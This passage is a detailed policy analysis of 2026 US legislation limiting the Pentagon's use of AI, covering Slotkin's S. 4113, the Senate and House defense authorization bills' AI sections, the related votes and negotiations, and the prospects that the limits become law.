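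Slotkin's office claimed that the committee had included her AI Guardrails Act, which it called the first AI regulation of its kind for the U.S. military. It counted 43 provisions she had led, including three of her own bills. The office also credited her with writing the Pentagon's guidelines on autonomous weapons into law, with rules on the chain of command and joint doctrine that match section 1653, and with section 1652, which would require AI contractors to give the Pentagon a detailed inventory of their models, data and hardware, including any safety filters.

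Other senators also claimed or received credit for the AI provisions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office listed "guardrails on the military's use of artificial intelligence" among the provisions she had fought for. Small Wars Journal (2026) credited Kelly with the provision that puts Directive 3000.09 into law. Slotkin's office credited Slotkin with the same provision.

Liang writes that the committee's text "largely tracks" the Coons-Reed bill and also includes substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. The details of section 1647 support this. Its policy of maximizing autonomy echoes the Coons-Reed bill's official title, its nuclear ban follows that bill's approach, and it creates the working group on autonomy that Coons and Reed proposed. The description of the section as temporary resembles a memo about their bill, which called for human oversight until AI became reliable enough.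 The section also uses Kelly's phrase "ultimate human responsibility".

But Slotkin introduced her bill on 17 March, almost three months before Coons and Reed introduced theirs on 8 June. On 2 June she already spoke as though her limits were in the base text. Reed negotiated that text as the committee's senior Democrat, so he may have drawn on Slotkin's bill for both the base text and his own bill. The similarity between the Coons-Reed bill and the committee's text does not show which came first.

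The three bans are the best evidence of her influence. They cover the same three subjects as S. 4113, and the surveillance ban repeats her list of verbs and her rule that the source of the data does not matter. This suggests that her bill helped decide what Congress would limit. But her office's claim that the committee included the AI Guardrails Act is too strong, because the committee's version leaves out the tests that made her surveillance and nuclear limits effective. Little of its system of reviews, tests and incident reports comes from her bill.

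### Why Republicans accepted it

No Republican on the committee appears to have explained the decision publicly. Staff who briefed reporters afterward discussed the drone command, ship purchases and limits on contractors' dividends, but Breaking Defense's account includes no explanation of the AI bans.

In its summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that the section "codifies in statute the DOD review process" for autonomous weapons and AI, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements and prohibited uses. This suggests that the majority saw the section mostly as making an existing Pentagon procedure permanent. A senator wary of new burdens on the military could accept that more easily than new restrictions.

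The wording would also have helped, since the surveillance ban forbids little that is now legal and the crisis clause protects fast deployment in wartime. Coons and Reed had designed their bill to appeal to both sides. In the announcement from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026), Coons said the bill would prevent deadly accidents while directing the Pentagon to use the technology, and Reed said the military needed every technical advantage. Section 1649 may have been another point of agreement, since it orders a study of how AI affects troops' skills, much like the one Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton had proposed.

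Republicans voted down two amendments in which Slotkin sought to keep the military out of elections, as described in *During Pentagon Budget Markup, Republicans Block Slotkin Amendments to Protect Elections* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026). Her aims included stopping troops from going to polling places and from seizing ballots or voting machines. The majority was willing to defeat her on subjects it cared about, so its acceptance of the AI section was a real choice. That acceptance is weaker evidence of support for S. 4113 itself, because Republicans accepted a looser text.

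### Slotkin's vote

Slotkin and eight other Democrats voted against the defense bill in committee. The other eight were Gillibrand, Kelly, Richard Blumenthal, Mazie Hirono, Tim Kaine, Elizabeth Warren, Gary Peters and Tammy Duckworth, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*. Reed and every Republican voted for it. Breaking Defense noted that nine votes against was unusually many for a bill that normally has bipartisan support.

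Slotkin objected to the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and to its silence on the war with Iran, which she called "the elephant in the room". She said the war was, by some estimates, costing taxpayers $1 billion a day. She also contrasted the spending with Trump's cuts to health care, food assistance and cancer research. She did not criticize the AI sections, and said the vote was tough because of what she had won, including the limits on AI and $200 million for an air base in Michigan.

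The other opponents whose reasons are known also objected to matters other than AI. Gillibrand cited Republicans' refusal to cut spending and to demand accountability for the war. Kaine said he could not support the bill unless the war ended or Congress voted to authorize it. Senator Mark Kelly said in his office's *Statement from Senator Kelly on National Defense Authorization Act Vote* that "more money is not a strategy".

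As a result, three of the senators who had done most to limit military AI voted against the bill that contained the limits. Their votes could not remove the AI sections, because Republicans had enough votes to approve the bill on their own. Democratic opposition would threaten the bill much more on the Senate floor, where it would need 60 votes to end debate. Slotkin said she was keeping her options open for the floor vote.

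## What did the House put in its defense bill?

H.R. 8800, the House defense bill, appears to include none of Slotkin's three limits. Its main section on military AI would order the Defense Department to revise its own policy and lists subjects for the revision to cover. Two other sections would create a system for reporting AI failures and bring new AI models onto the department's platforms faster.

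The three sections first appeared in a draft that committee leaders released in May, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The committee renumbered them in the version it reported on 15 June, which Bill Sponsor reproduces. Weapons policy moved from section 1513 to 1524, incident reports from 1501 to 1502, and rapid deployment from 1512 to 1523. The House took up the June version on the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a floor amendment to section 1524 cited it by its new number. The bill that passed on 22 July therefore very probably keeps the June numbering. The May draft gives the wording of all three sections, though the committee could have changed it before reporting the bill.

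### An order to revise the Pentagon's policy

Section 1524 would give the secretary one year after enactment to update the department's policies on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09. The update would also have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The draft lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching a weapon to a target) and recommendations to attack.

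The draft requires the department to have a policy on mission planning and target selection, but it sets no limits on either. Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported that lawmakers wanted to "expand limits on autonomous weapons" to both activities.

That policy would need criteria for sorting systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of their use. For each category, the department would have to set rules on approval, validation and oversight. The policy would also have to cover operator intervention, audit records, testing and training, safeguards for systems in temporary use, fast fielding after software changes, and periodic review.

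The draft qualifies several of these demands. Approval rules must be "appropriate and operationally responsive", and rules on operator intervention must be "realistic and combat-effective". An official who wanted lighter rules could cite those words to argue against a slow review or a control link that an enemy might jam.

The section does not include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." The secretary could delete the phrase from the directive and still comply, as long as the new policy addressed human involvement and operator intervention in some way. The Senate committee's bill would put the phrase into law.

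The House section also would not stop the secretary from loosening the policy after finishing it. The department would have to give Congress a progress report after 180 days, a briefing within 30 days of completing the update, and a report every six months until the end of 2032, but it would not need permission to make further changes.

The House section would extend the rewrite President Trump ordered in June so that it also covers planning and targeting software, and would involve Congress in following the rewrite. Small Wars Journal wrote that Kelly's provision in the Senate bill would "effectively override" Trump's order by protecting human involvement. The House section could hardly override the order, since it also requires a rewrite and prescribes no level of human involvement.

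The White House objected to "metrics" for human involvement, but the May draft does not require any. It mentions human involvement only as a factor in sorting systems into categories. Either the budget office read those categories as metrics, or the committee added stricter wording before it reported the bill.

An advantage of the House method is that officials could move a type of system into a stricter category without waiting for the next defense bill, though they could just as easily move it into a looser one.

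### What each bill would require for a target list

Suppose air campaign planners feed drone video and intercepted calls into an AI tool. The tool returns a ranked list of 200 buildings, and officers decide which ones to bomb. Slotkin's weapons limit would not apply, because people choose the targets.

The House bill clearly covers this tool, but the planners would have no new duties on the day it became law. The section does not require the department to suspend current operations or programs during the update, so the planners could use the tool under the old rules for up to a year, or longer if the secretary missed the deadline, since the section sets no penalty for that. The new policy could satisfy the section by requiring officers to check every building against a source that does not use AI, as Representative Barrett's bill would, or by requiring only a training course and an occasional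 review of the software.

The Senate committee's bill would put the duties in law. Its rules on review, realistic testing and record-keeping would apply to the tool if it helped officers validate targets or decide to attack them. A secretary could not remove those rules by rewriting a directive, although the bill's crisis clause might weaken them.

The House draft's reference to "target development" would also cover a tool that only suggests targets, which the Senate text may not cover. The House bill therefore applies to an earlier stage of planning an attack, but it leaves the department to decide what that coverage requires. Neither bill would require an officer to examine each of the 200 buildings, and neither would set a minimum time for doing so.

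Congress might learn more about the tool under the House bill, which would require reports every six months on the systems and uses that officials had reviewed, and whether officials had approved, restricted or suspended each one. If the reports showed that the department had approved every targeting tool without restrictions, a committee could at least ask why.

### Reports of AI failures

The House was more willing to set legal duties for reporting AI failures. Section 1502 would create a permanent program under title 10 to collect and analyze reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The program seems to have survived the floor debate, because Govinfo, the government's publishing site, lists the passed bill as referring to section 2224b of title 10, the number the draft gave the program.

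The program would cover all of the department's AI systems, not only weapons. An incident could be unintended harm, a serious loss of performance, or behavior that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. If the targeting tool put a school on its target list and an officer caught the mistake before a strike, the unit would probably still have to report it.

An incident also includes any event in which a system operates outside "approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". This could help expose some illegal surveillance. For example, if software that scans the department's own networks began collecting private messages from people outside the department without authorization, staff would have to report it. But the department approves its own guardrails, so surveillance its lawyers had cleared would probably not count as an incident.

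For problems that need a department-wide response, officials would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that the department had carried out the plan's fixes before it continued to use the system. This is the closest that the House's three AI sections come to a prohibition. It has a loophole, because the draft refers to the mitigation measures "if any" in the plan, so officials would have nothing to confirm if the plan included none.

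Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report problems in good faith, and the department could not punish them for the report alone. A supplier's engineers might be the first to notice a fault in a model.

Every year from 2027 to 2031, the secretary would have to send Congress the number of reports, the main trends and the corrective actions. The Senate committee's incident repository has no such requirement.

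### Faster deployment of AI models

Section 1523 would require the department's chief AI office to create a framework for adding AI systems to shared platforms, with the goal of adding them within 30 days of their public release. The section's definition of a shared platform excludes platforms that serve a single program or mission. GenAI.mil, the platform for which Anthropic and the department were negotiating in 2025, seems to fit the definition.

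The framework would include security reviews, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and supply chain checks. It would also reuse paperwork from earlier approvals to save time. Existing testing rules would still apply, so officials could not legally skip a required test to meet the 30-day goal.

The bill could still tempt the chief AI office to test less in order to move faster. The office would have to measure how long it took to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update systems. It would also have to report to Congress every year through fiscal 2030 on its progress toward the 30-day goal and explain any delays. Those reports would not have to mention errors or failed tests.

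The draft does not address the "any lawful use" terms that the department demands from suppliers. Another section, 1522, would restrict the use of AI from "certain artificial intelligence companies", according to its title. This would limit which companies' products the department may use, but not how it may use them.

The committee's instructions, released with the draft, also encourage the Pentagon to adopt AI. One is headed "Accelerating Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Joint Planning and Decision Advantage". If AI agents took over more of the planning before an attack, the policy that section 1524 requires would govern much more of the military's work.

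### Amendments in committee

Chairman Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced H.R. 8800 together, so the AI sections had the backing of both parties' leaders on the committee, at least as part of a larger draft. In the *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027*, committee Democrats praised the bill's bipartisan work to help the services "innovate and field capabilities faster" while Congress kept its oversight, a description that fits the AI sections well.

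The committee adopted by voice vote the part of the draft that contained them, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Committee Markup Amendment Tracker*. Members considered more than 900 amendments in 14 hours and then approved the whole bill 44 to 12, with only Democrats voting against it, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026).

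The tracker lists sponsors and tallies for the contested amendments but not their subjects, so it does not show whether any would have limited AI. Sara Jacobs, who later cosponsored Barrett's bill on autonomous weapons, lost six recorded votes, one of them by 27 to 28. *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others* (Salem, 2026) reports that several amendments concerned nuclear weapons, but the tracker does not show which ones.

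Some of the technology amendments that passed without a recorded vote were only requests for information. In *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*, a House Armed Services Committee package of such amendments, Texas Republican Ronny Jackson requested a report on the Pentagon's plans for a defense AI institute.

### Amendments on the floor

The rule for the July debate allowed 320 amendments. Judging by the summaries in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Floor Amendment Tracker*, none would have limited AI in nuclear launch, domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and none included Slotkin's language. The tracker omits amendments that the Rules Committee blocked, so a member may have proposed such a limit without getting a vote.

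Barrett, Jacobs and Don Beyer had introduced their bill on autonomous weapons only four days before the debate. Barrett and Jacobs each had an amendment on the list, but on other subjects. Barrett's was about aircraft collision avoidance, and Jacobs's was about a forum on national security investment.

André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, sponsored the only listed change to section 1524. His amendment would require the department to publish an unclassified summary of each six-monthly report on its AI policy "to the maximum extent practicable". The House adopted it by voice vote in a package with many others, so it had no separate recorded vote. Outside critics could learn from the summaries how many systems the department had approved or suspended, which they might otherwise never find out, though the department would decide how much it was practicable to publish.

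Most other AI amendments in these packages promoted the use of AI or dealt with foreign threats. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, won a requirement for a strategy to expand AI across the department and its suppliers. Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, won a report on speeding up the purchase of cheap autonomy modules for small drones, with a focus on targeting.

The House addressed commercial surveillance mainly as a danger to American troops. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, added a pilot program to stop phone apps from exposing service members to commercial tracking and "pattern-of-life analysis". Slotkin's bill would restrict the department's use of AI for that kind of tracking and analysis of people in the United States. Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, added a requirement for standard definitions of "commercially available information" and related terms. Clear definitions might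 make a later limit on purchased data easier to write, but the amendment's summary mentions no such limit.

One recorded vote came close to the subject of AI monitoring. The House voted 265 to 161 to remove a pilot program that would have used voice-based risk assessment to pick service members for drug tests. Such software might well count as AI under S. 4113. The amendment, which Lauren Boebert offered on behalf of Chip Roy, canceled only that program and set no general rule.

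Section 231 of the bill also creates a pilot program on technologies for authenticating "human authorization for consequential actions". Judging by its title, the program would test ways to prove who approved an action, which could help investigators after a mistaken attack. It would not require human approval. An amendment by Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, would end all of the bill's pilot programs within two years of enactment.

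## What happened to the defense bill, and what chance do the limits have now?

As of 8 December 2026, Congress does not seem to have passed the fiscal 2027 NDAA, and none of the proposed limits on military AI has become law. The House passed its version in July. In its only known vote on its own version, the Senate refused to take it up. Negotiators have since worked on a compromise text, which does not seem to be public yet.

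### The votes in June and July

On 30 June the House rejected the rule for debating H.R. 8800 by 198 votes to 224. Democrats hold fewer than 224 seats, so some Republicans must have voted against their own leaders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority leader then moved to reconsider the vote, which gave the leadership a way to bring the same rule back.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune had moved on 24 June to take up S. 4784 and filed for cloture. The cloture vote failed on 14 July, as Democrats protested the war with Iran, with 50 in favor and 46 against. It needed 60 votes to pass. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) shows that Slotkin voted no, as did every other Democrat present and the two independents, Angus King and Bernie Sanders. All 50 votes in favor came from Republicans.

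Thune also voted no on his own motion, probably so that he could ask for the vote again, which only a senator on the winning side can do. If he and the two absent Republicans had all voted yes, the motion would have had 53 votes, so Republicans needed at least seven votes from outside their party and got none.

The House tried again with a new rule and passed H.R. 8800 on 22 July by 216 to 212. Two switched votes would have defeated the bill, because a tied vote fails in the House. The committee had approved the bill by a wide margin in June, but the version the House passed also included the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote. That addition made the Senate very unlikely to accept the House bill as it stood.

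None of these three votes measured support for the AI limits. In the Senate, Slotkin, Gillibrand, Schiff, Coons, Reed and Kelly all voted against taking up a bill that contained limits they had worked for, and Reed had voted for the same bill in committee. Slotkin opposed it in committee in June, citing its cost and its failure to address the war. In the House, the best-known dispute was over the voting act. No member of either chamber seems to have cited the AI sections as a reason for opposing the bill.

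Because the cloture vote failed, the Senate never began debate. Schiff and other senators outside the committee therefore could not offer amendments to tighten the limits, and no Republican could force a vote on removing them. The limits reached the negotiators with one committee's approval but without a vote by either chamber.

### The negotiations since August

The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill again. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute analysis of 15 October, still compared the bill the House had passed with the one the Senate committee had approved.

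This has recent precedents. The Senate never passed its own version of the NDAA for fiscal 2022, 2023 or 2025, and each time negotiators used the committee's bill as the Senate's position. In the closest precedent, the fiscal 2022 bill, cloture failed in late November 2021, and President Biden signed a compromise four weeks later.

Without a Senate-passed bill there is no formal conference, so the senior members of the two committees negotiate in private. They are not bound by the conference rules that limit negotiators to subjects one chamber has already approved. They can add new bills late and drop a section without a recorded vote on it. Both chambers then usually vote on the result as an amendment to another bill already far along. In December 2025 leaders used an unrelated Senate bill, S. 1071, according to IANS's *US Congress unveils compromise fiscal 2026 defense bill*. The final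 law for fiscal 2027 may therefore be neither H.R. 8800 nor S. 4784, and anyone tracking only those two bills could miss it.

Outside groups kept lobbying through the fall. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the four people with the most influence over the text: Roger Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate, and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called for "robust guardrails" in the same bill. None of the four leaders seems to have said publicly what should happen to the AI sections.

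The watchdog group POGO called the NDAA "almost done" in a review of its recommendations for the bill. The clearest sign of progress came on 3 December, when Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills on chip exports. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass*, wrote that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and cited a Bloomberg report that the whole defense package might come out within days.

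It had apparently not come out by the following week. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was still urging the Senate to pass the chip controls in the defense bill. A day later, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* still directed visitors to the amendments from the July floor debate.

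The chip bills are easy to confuse with Slotkin's limits because news reports describe both as AI measures in the defense bill. The chip bills would restrict what American companies sell abroad. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months, and another would require exporters to track advanced chips after they leave the country. Neither would affect how the Pentagon uses AI, so their success would not be direct evidence about the prospects of section 1647, the Senate committee's limits on military AI.

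In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to get a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defense bill. A year later the idea returned with support from Republicans such as Banks and from Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and House and Senate leaders agreed to include it. Negotiators softened one part, so that foreign makers of chip equipment would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

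Section 1647 needs fewer approvals than the chip bills did, because its subject falls mainly under the Armed Services Committees. But no Republican has campaigned publicly for it as Banks has for the chip controls.

### What the NDAA's record can predict

Congress has enacted an NDAA every year since the early 1960s, about 65 in a row. A simple way to turn such a run into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record. It gives

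(65 + 1) / (65 + 2) ≈ 98.5%

as the chance that the next attempt will succeed. The formula treats every year as alike, and this year's bill has had a harder time than most. On the other hand, leaders of both parties care about keeping the streak going and have rescued late bills before. Two recent NDAAs became law in the last days of a Congress: President Obama signed the fiscal 2013 act on 2 January 2013, and the Senate completed the override of President Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 act on 1 January 2021. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so lateness alone is not yet a reason to expect failure.

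An NDAA of some kind is therefore very likely. For a particular limit the calculation has a second step:

chance that the limit becomes law = chance that the NDAA becomes law × chance that the final NDAA contains the limit

If negotiators had a 50% chance of keeping the limit, its chance of becoming law would be 98.5% × 50%, or about 49%. If they had a 10% chance of keeping it, the result would be just under 10%. The NDAA's record of passage barely affects the difference between those results. That record covers whole bills, and Congress has kept it going partly by removing provisions that threatened passage.

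Negotiators released the previous year's compromise, a bill of about $900 billion, on 7 December 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025), it left out wider coverage of fertility treatment and a housing package. Fox News reported that it also omitted a ban on a digital dollar and a provision to stop states from regulating AI.

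President Trump's support was not enough to keep the provision on state AI laws in the bill, and he issued an executive order on the subject instead. Support from a few minority-party senators is therefore no guarantee that a provision will survive.

The ban on a digital dollar failed for a different reason. House aides told Fox News that it had become tied to the housing package and that the concessions needed to keep both were unacceptable. A limit on AI could also be dropped in a trade over something unrelated, even if no negotiator objected to it.

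### Which limits might survive

No analyst seems to have published odds for the AI sections. The positions of the House, the Senate committee and the White House suggest that the limits that would change the least are the easiest to keep, which is discouraging for Slotkin.

The nuclear ban probably has the best chance of the three. It covers only the decision to launch, would require almost nothing of the department, and has no known public opponent. Its main weakness is that the House bill has no matching section, so the House's negotiators would have to accept it as a concession or as something too minor to fight over.

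The surveillance limit also has a fair chance, because the Senate text forbids little that is now legal and a Republican negotiator would give up little by accepting it. But the limit would apply to the National Security Agency, and the Intelligence Committees may want a say in anything that affects the agency's work.

The rules on autonomous weapons are the most at risk. In July the White House objected even to the House's milder section 1524, so it would probably resist the Senate's longer list of duties. As a convenient substitute, negotiators could keep the House's order to update Directive 3000.09, add the Senate's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and drop most of the Senate's detailed duties. Slotkin could then say that Congress had put human judgment into law, but the Pentagon would decide what the phrase meant.

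A system for reporting AI failures may have a better chance of becoming law than any of the limits. Both bills would create one, so the negotiators only have to settle the details.

Democrats have some bargaining power because the compromise will also need 60 votes to pass the Senate, but they may not use it on AI. In the summer they said they objected to the war and the cost, and both disputes continue. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in early December, Trump said of Iran, "We can finish them off anytime we want", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes coverage by Breaking Defense. Democrats are also likely to insist on removing the SAVE America Act. If they win large concessions on two or three of these issues, they may not hold out for the AI limits as well.

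Reed has the most reason of any negotiator to defend the limits, since the Senate text largely follows the bill he wrote with Coons. Slotkin, Gillibrand and Kelly are in a weaker position because they voted against the NDAA in committee and against taking it up, and negotiators short of votes have more reason to please senators who might vote for the bill. If the limits survive, all three may again have to choose between voting for a bill whose cost or war policy they oppose and voting against limits they asked for.

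When the text appears, its section numbers will probably differ from those in either bill, so it is safer to search for "appropriate levels of human judgment" to find the weapons standard and "initiate the launch or detonation" to find the nuclear ban. The wording is law only if it is in the statute itself, because the accompanying explanatory statement, like a committee report, is not law.

### The defense spending bill

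The NDAA authorizes programs, while a separate appropriations bill provides the money. Congress could limit AI in the appropriations bill with a sentence beginning "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used". Defense spending laws have long contained such conditions, including one that bars the National Security Agency from using the funds to target Americans under its main foreign surveillance authority.

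A spending limit would have one enforcement advantage over S. 4113, which has no penalties. The Government Accountability Office generally treats spending on a forbidden purpose as a violation of the Antideficiency Act, so the department would have to report it to Congress, and officials who broke that law knowingly and willfully could face prosecution. But a limit in a spending bill normally lasts only as long as the money it covers, so Congress would have to renew it every year.

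This method also suits some limits better than others. A ban on paying for AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons would fit in one sentence. The Senate's testing and record-keeping requirements would not, because they tell officials to do things. House rules discourage adding such duties to spending bills, although the House can waive those rules.

Appropriators were slower than the Armed Services Committees. House appropriators released a $1 trillion defense bill on 10 June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). By 11 August, three of the four House and Senate committees that handle the defense budget had finished their versions, leaving only the Senate appropriators (McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*).

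The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated 15 November and carries Mitch McConnell's name. It contains no known limit on military AI, and none of the senators who wrote AI bills seems to have said that it does. The majority's summary, the committee's *Defense, 2027*, emphasizes munitions, missile defense, drones and aircraft. Coons is well placed to propose a limit because he is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that wrote the draft, but he does not appear to have done so publicly.

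The larger obstacle is the size of the budget. The Senate draft would provide about $1.07 trillion, including nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money outside the regular bill. Hegseth told the Reagan forum that the administration's full request of $1.5 trillion was an "absolute requirement". Democrats called it "not realistic", according to Newsroom America. Budget director Russell Vought, who wants the larger sum, said that lawmakers could still reach a bipartisan deal and that there were other ways to finish before the end of the year if talks broke down. He was talking about the budget and did not mention AI.

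If the talks fail, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which keeps money flowing at roughly the previous year's levels and on the same conditions. A new limit would be hard to add to one, because leaders usually try to keep additions out. Such a resolution is a real possibility. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, fiscal 2025 was the first year in which the military operated under one for the entire year.

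Republicans might instead seek some of the money through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote requirement. The AI limits could hardly pass that way, since Senate rules let opponents strike provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. The spending route is therefore possible for a short ban but unlikely this year.

### Starting again in January

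S. 4113 has almost no chance of passing on its own before 3 January. It is still in committee, and moving it quickly enough would require the consent of every senator. If it does not pass, it will lapse on that date, along with the other Senate bills on military AI and H.R. 9729, the bipartisan House bill on autonomous weapons. Slotkin's term runs until January 2031, so she can reintroduce her bill immediately.

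She would do so in a friendlier Congress. Brest (2026) wrote in *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* on 16 November that Republicans had only weeks left before an incoming Democratic majority took power. Democrats will thus control at least one chamber, where they will chair the Armed Services Committee and write the base text of the next NDAA.

A Democratic House would make the bigger difference to the limits, because the House produced the weaker AI sections in 2026. A Democratic majority could put Slotkin's three limits in the base text, allow floor votes on tougher versions and pass them without Republican votes. Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, would be the likely chair. He joined Rogers in releasing the 2026 draft, which lacked the three limits, but he was negotiating from the minority then, and it is unclear how much he would ask for as chair.

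If Democrats won the Senate, Reed would probably chair the committee, and he could start from section 1647 instead of having to persuade Wicker to accept it. Democrats would still need Republican votes to reach 60. If Republicans kept the Senate, Wicker could offer the same loose limits again or omit them.

Negotiators would find it harder to drop similar limits in both chambers' bills than limits that only one committee had approved. Even then, President Trump's term lasts until January 2029, and his officials could again press the negotiators for changes.

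Even if the next Congress is more willing to pass the limits, a fiscal 2028 NDAA on the usual schedule would not become law until around December 2027. The Pentagon expects its Autonomous Warfare Command to be operating by then.

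## Is Congress behind on setting limits for AI, as Slotkin argues?

Congress is behind in the sense that, as of 8 December 2026, no federal law appears to specifically ban the Defense Department from using AI for any of the three purposes in S. 4113. But Slotkin has sometimes overstated the gap. Congress had passed several measures on military AI before she introduced her bill, though most only require the department to study the subject or report on it.

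Slotkin made her broadest claim at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing shortly before she introduced the bill. She told Trump administration nominees that they had "really no guidelines" and "really no law" to follow, The Independent reported. She said Congress was at fault, "on a bipartisan basis", not the nominees. Her office added in a press release that the Pentagon should be "the first place to start". In the bill's one-page summary, she wrote that the law should "anticipate future trends" in AI as well as keep up with them.

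Someone could agree that limits are missing without blaming Congress or wanting to start with defense, so these claims need separate answers.

In her June interview with ChinaTalk, Slotkin compared AI to the internet in 1988, when a few people could see what was coming but the country failed to set "rules of the road". She said a healthy Congress would talk about AI every day, but this one was busy talking about invading Greenland. She was also working on a veterans' health care bill that would let AI help process claims faster but not decide which veteran got a benefit or an operation.

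The one-page summary argues instead that some decisions should stay with people "regardless of the merits" of letting AI make them. S. 4113 applies this principle to nuclear launch, where it allows no exceptions, but not to autonomous weapons, where the secretary could waive the limit for a machine that performed at least as well as people.

### What Congress had already done

Congress had advice on these questions five years before S. 4113. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of technology executives and former officials. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China to break any promise they made.

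The first serious attempt to put a nuclear limit into law was the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Ted Lieu of California, both Democrats, introduced in April 2023. It would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, without meaningful human control. The bill was stricter than Slotkin's nuclear limit because it covered targeting and used a spending ban, which is easier to enforce. It never got a committee vote in either chamber and lapsed in January 2025.

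Congress returned to the subject in the fiscal 2025 NDAA, which became law in December 2024. Section 1638 makes it U.S. policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, the same final step that Slotkin's bill covers. The policy is worded only as what "should" happen. Automating a launch in spite of it would be awkward for the department, but the section does not clearly forbid it and sets no penalty.

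The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which President Trump signed three months before Slotkin introduced her bill, has more on AI. The main provisions from the three most recent acts are:

| NDAA | Section | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 251 | Requires notice to Congress within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09 | Report |
| Fiscal 2025 | 1066 | Requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Report |
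| Fiscal 2025 | 1638 | Declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | Statement of policy |
| Fiscal 2026 | 1061 | Requires notice to Congress of waivers of Directive 3000.09 | Report |
| Fiscal 2026 | 1532 | Bars AI from DeepSeek and certain other companies tied to foreign adversaries | Ban on suppliers |
| Fiscal 2026 | 1533 | Creates a team to set standards for assessing AI models | Internal duty |
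| Fiscal 2026 | 1535 | Creates a committee to study the most advanced future AI | Internal duty |

Section 1532 is the only ban, and it applies to AI based on who makes it. In June, Senator Elissa Slotkin's office said her act would "for the first time" set limits on the Pentagon's use of AI. That claim is fair if it means limits on what the Pentagon may use AI for.

### Why reporting is not a limit

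The 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review for a drone that picks its own targets, but the deputy secretary can waive that review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 would then require the department to tell the defense committees about the waiver. The committees could ask questions, hold a hearing or try to cut the drone's funding, but the department could use the drone in the meantime.

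Today, members of Congress who object to such drones have to pass a law to stop the department from using them. Under a ban, the department would instead have to persuade Congress to change the law before using one. Slotkin's own weapons limit falls between the two, because the department would judge for itself whether the drone met it.

The reporting duties also depend on a policy that the department controls. If it deleted the senior review from the directive, there would be no review to waive, and Congress would receive no section 1061 notices about it. Section 251 partly closes this gap by requiring the department to report the deletion to Congress within 30 days. The same duty applies to the rewrite Trump ordered in June, so the defense committees should learn of a new directive even if the department never publishes it.

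Congress could use reports to learn how often officials waive their own rules and which weapons they approve, which would help members write better limits later. Reporting requirements also attract less opposition than bans, which probably explains why Congress has passed so many more of them.

### Does existing law already cover these uses?

The argument against Slotkin's first claim is that the law already governs what the military does, whatever tools it uses. The Pentagon took roughly this view of surveillance in its dispute with Anthropic.

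Slotkin's own summary supports part of this argument and shows that "really no law" is an exaggeration. It lists the Constitution, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and the National Security Act of 1947 as laws that protect people from unreasonable searches and from profiling based solely on their speech or associations. It describes her surveillance limit as reinforcing "these existing protections". The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts the records that agencies keep about how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for law enforcement.

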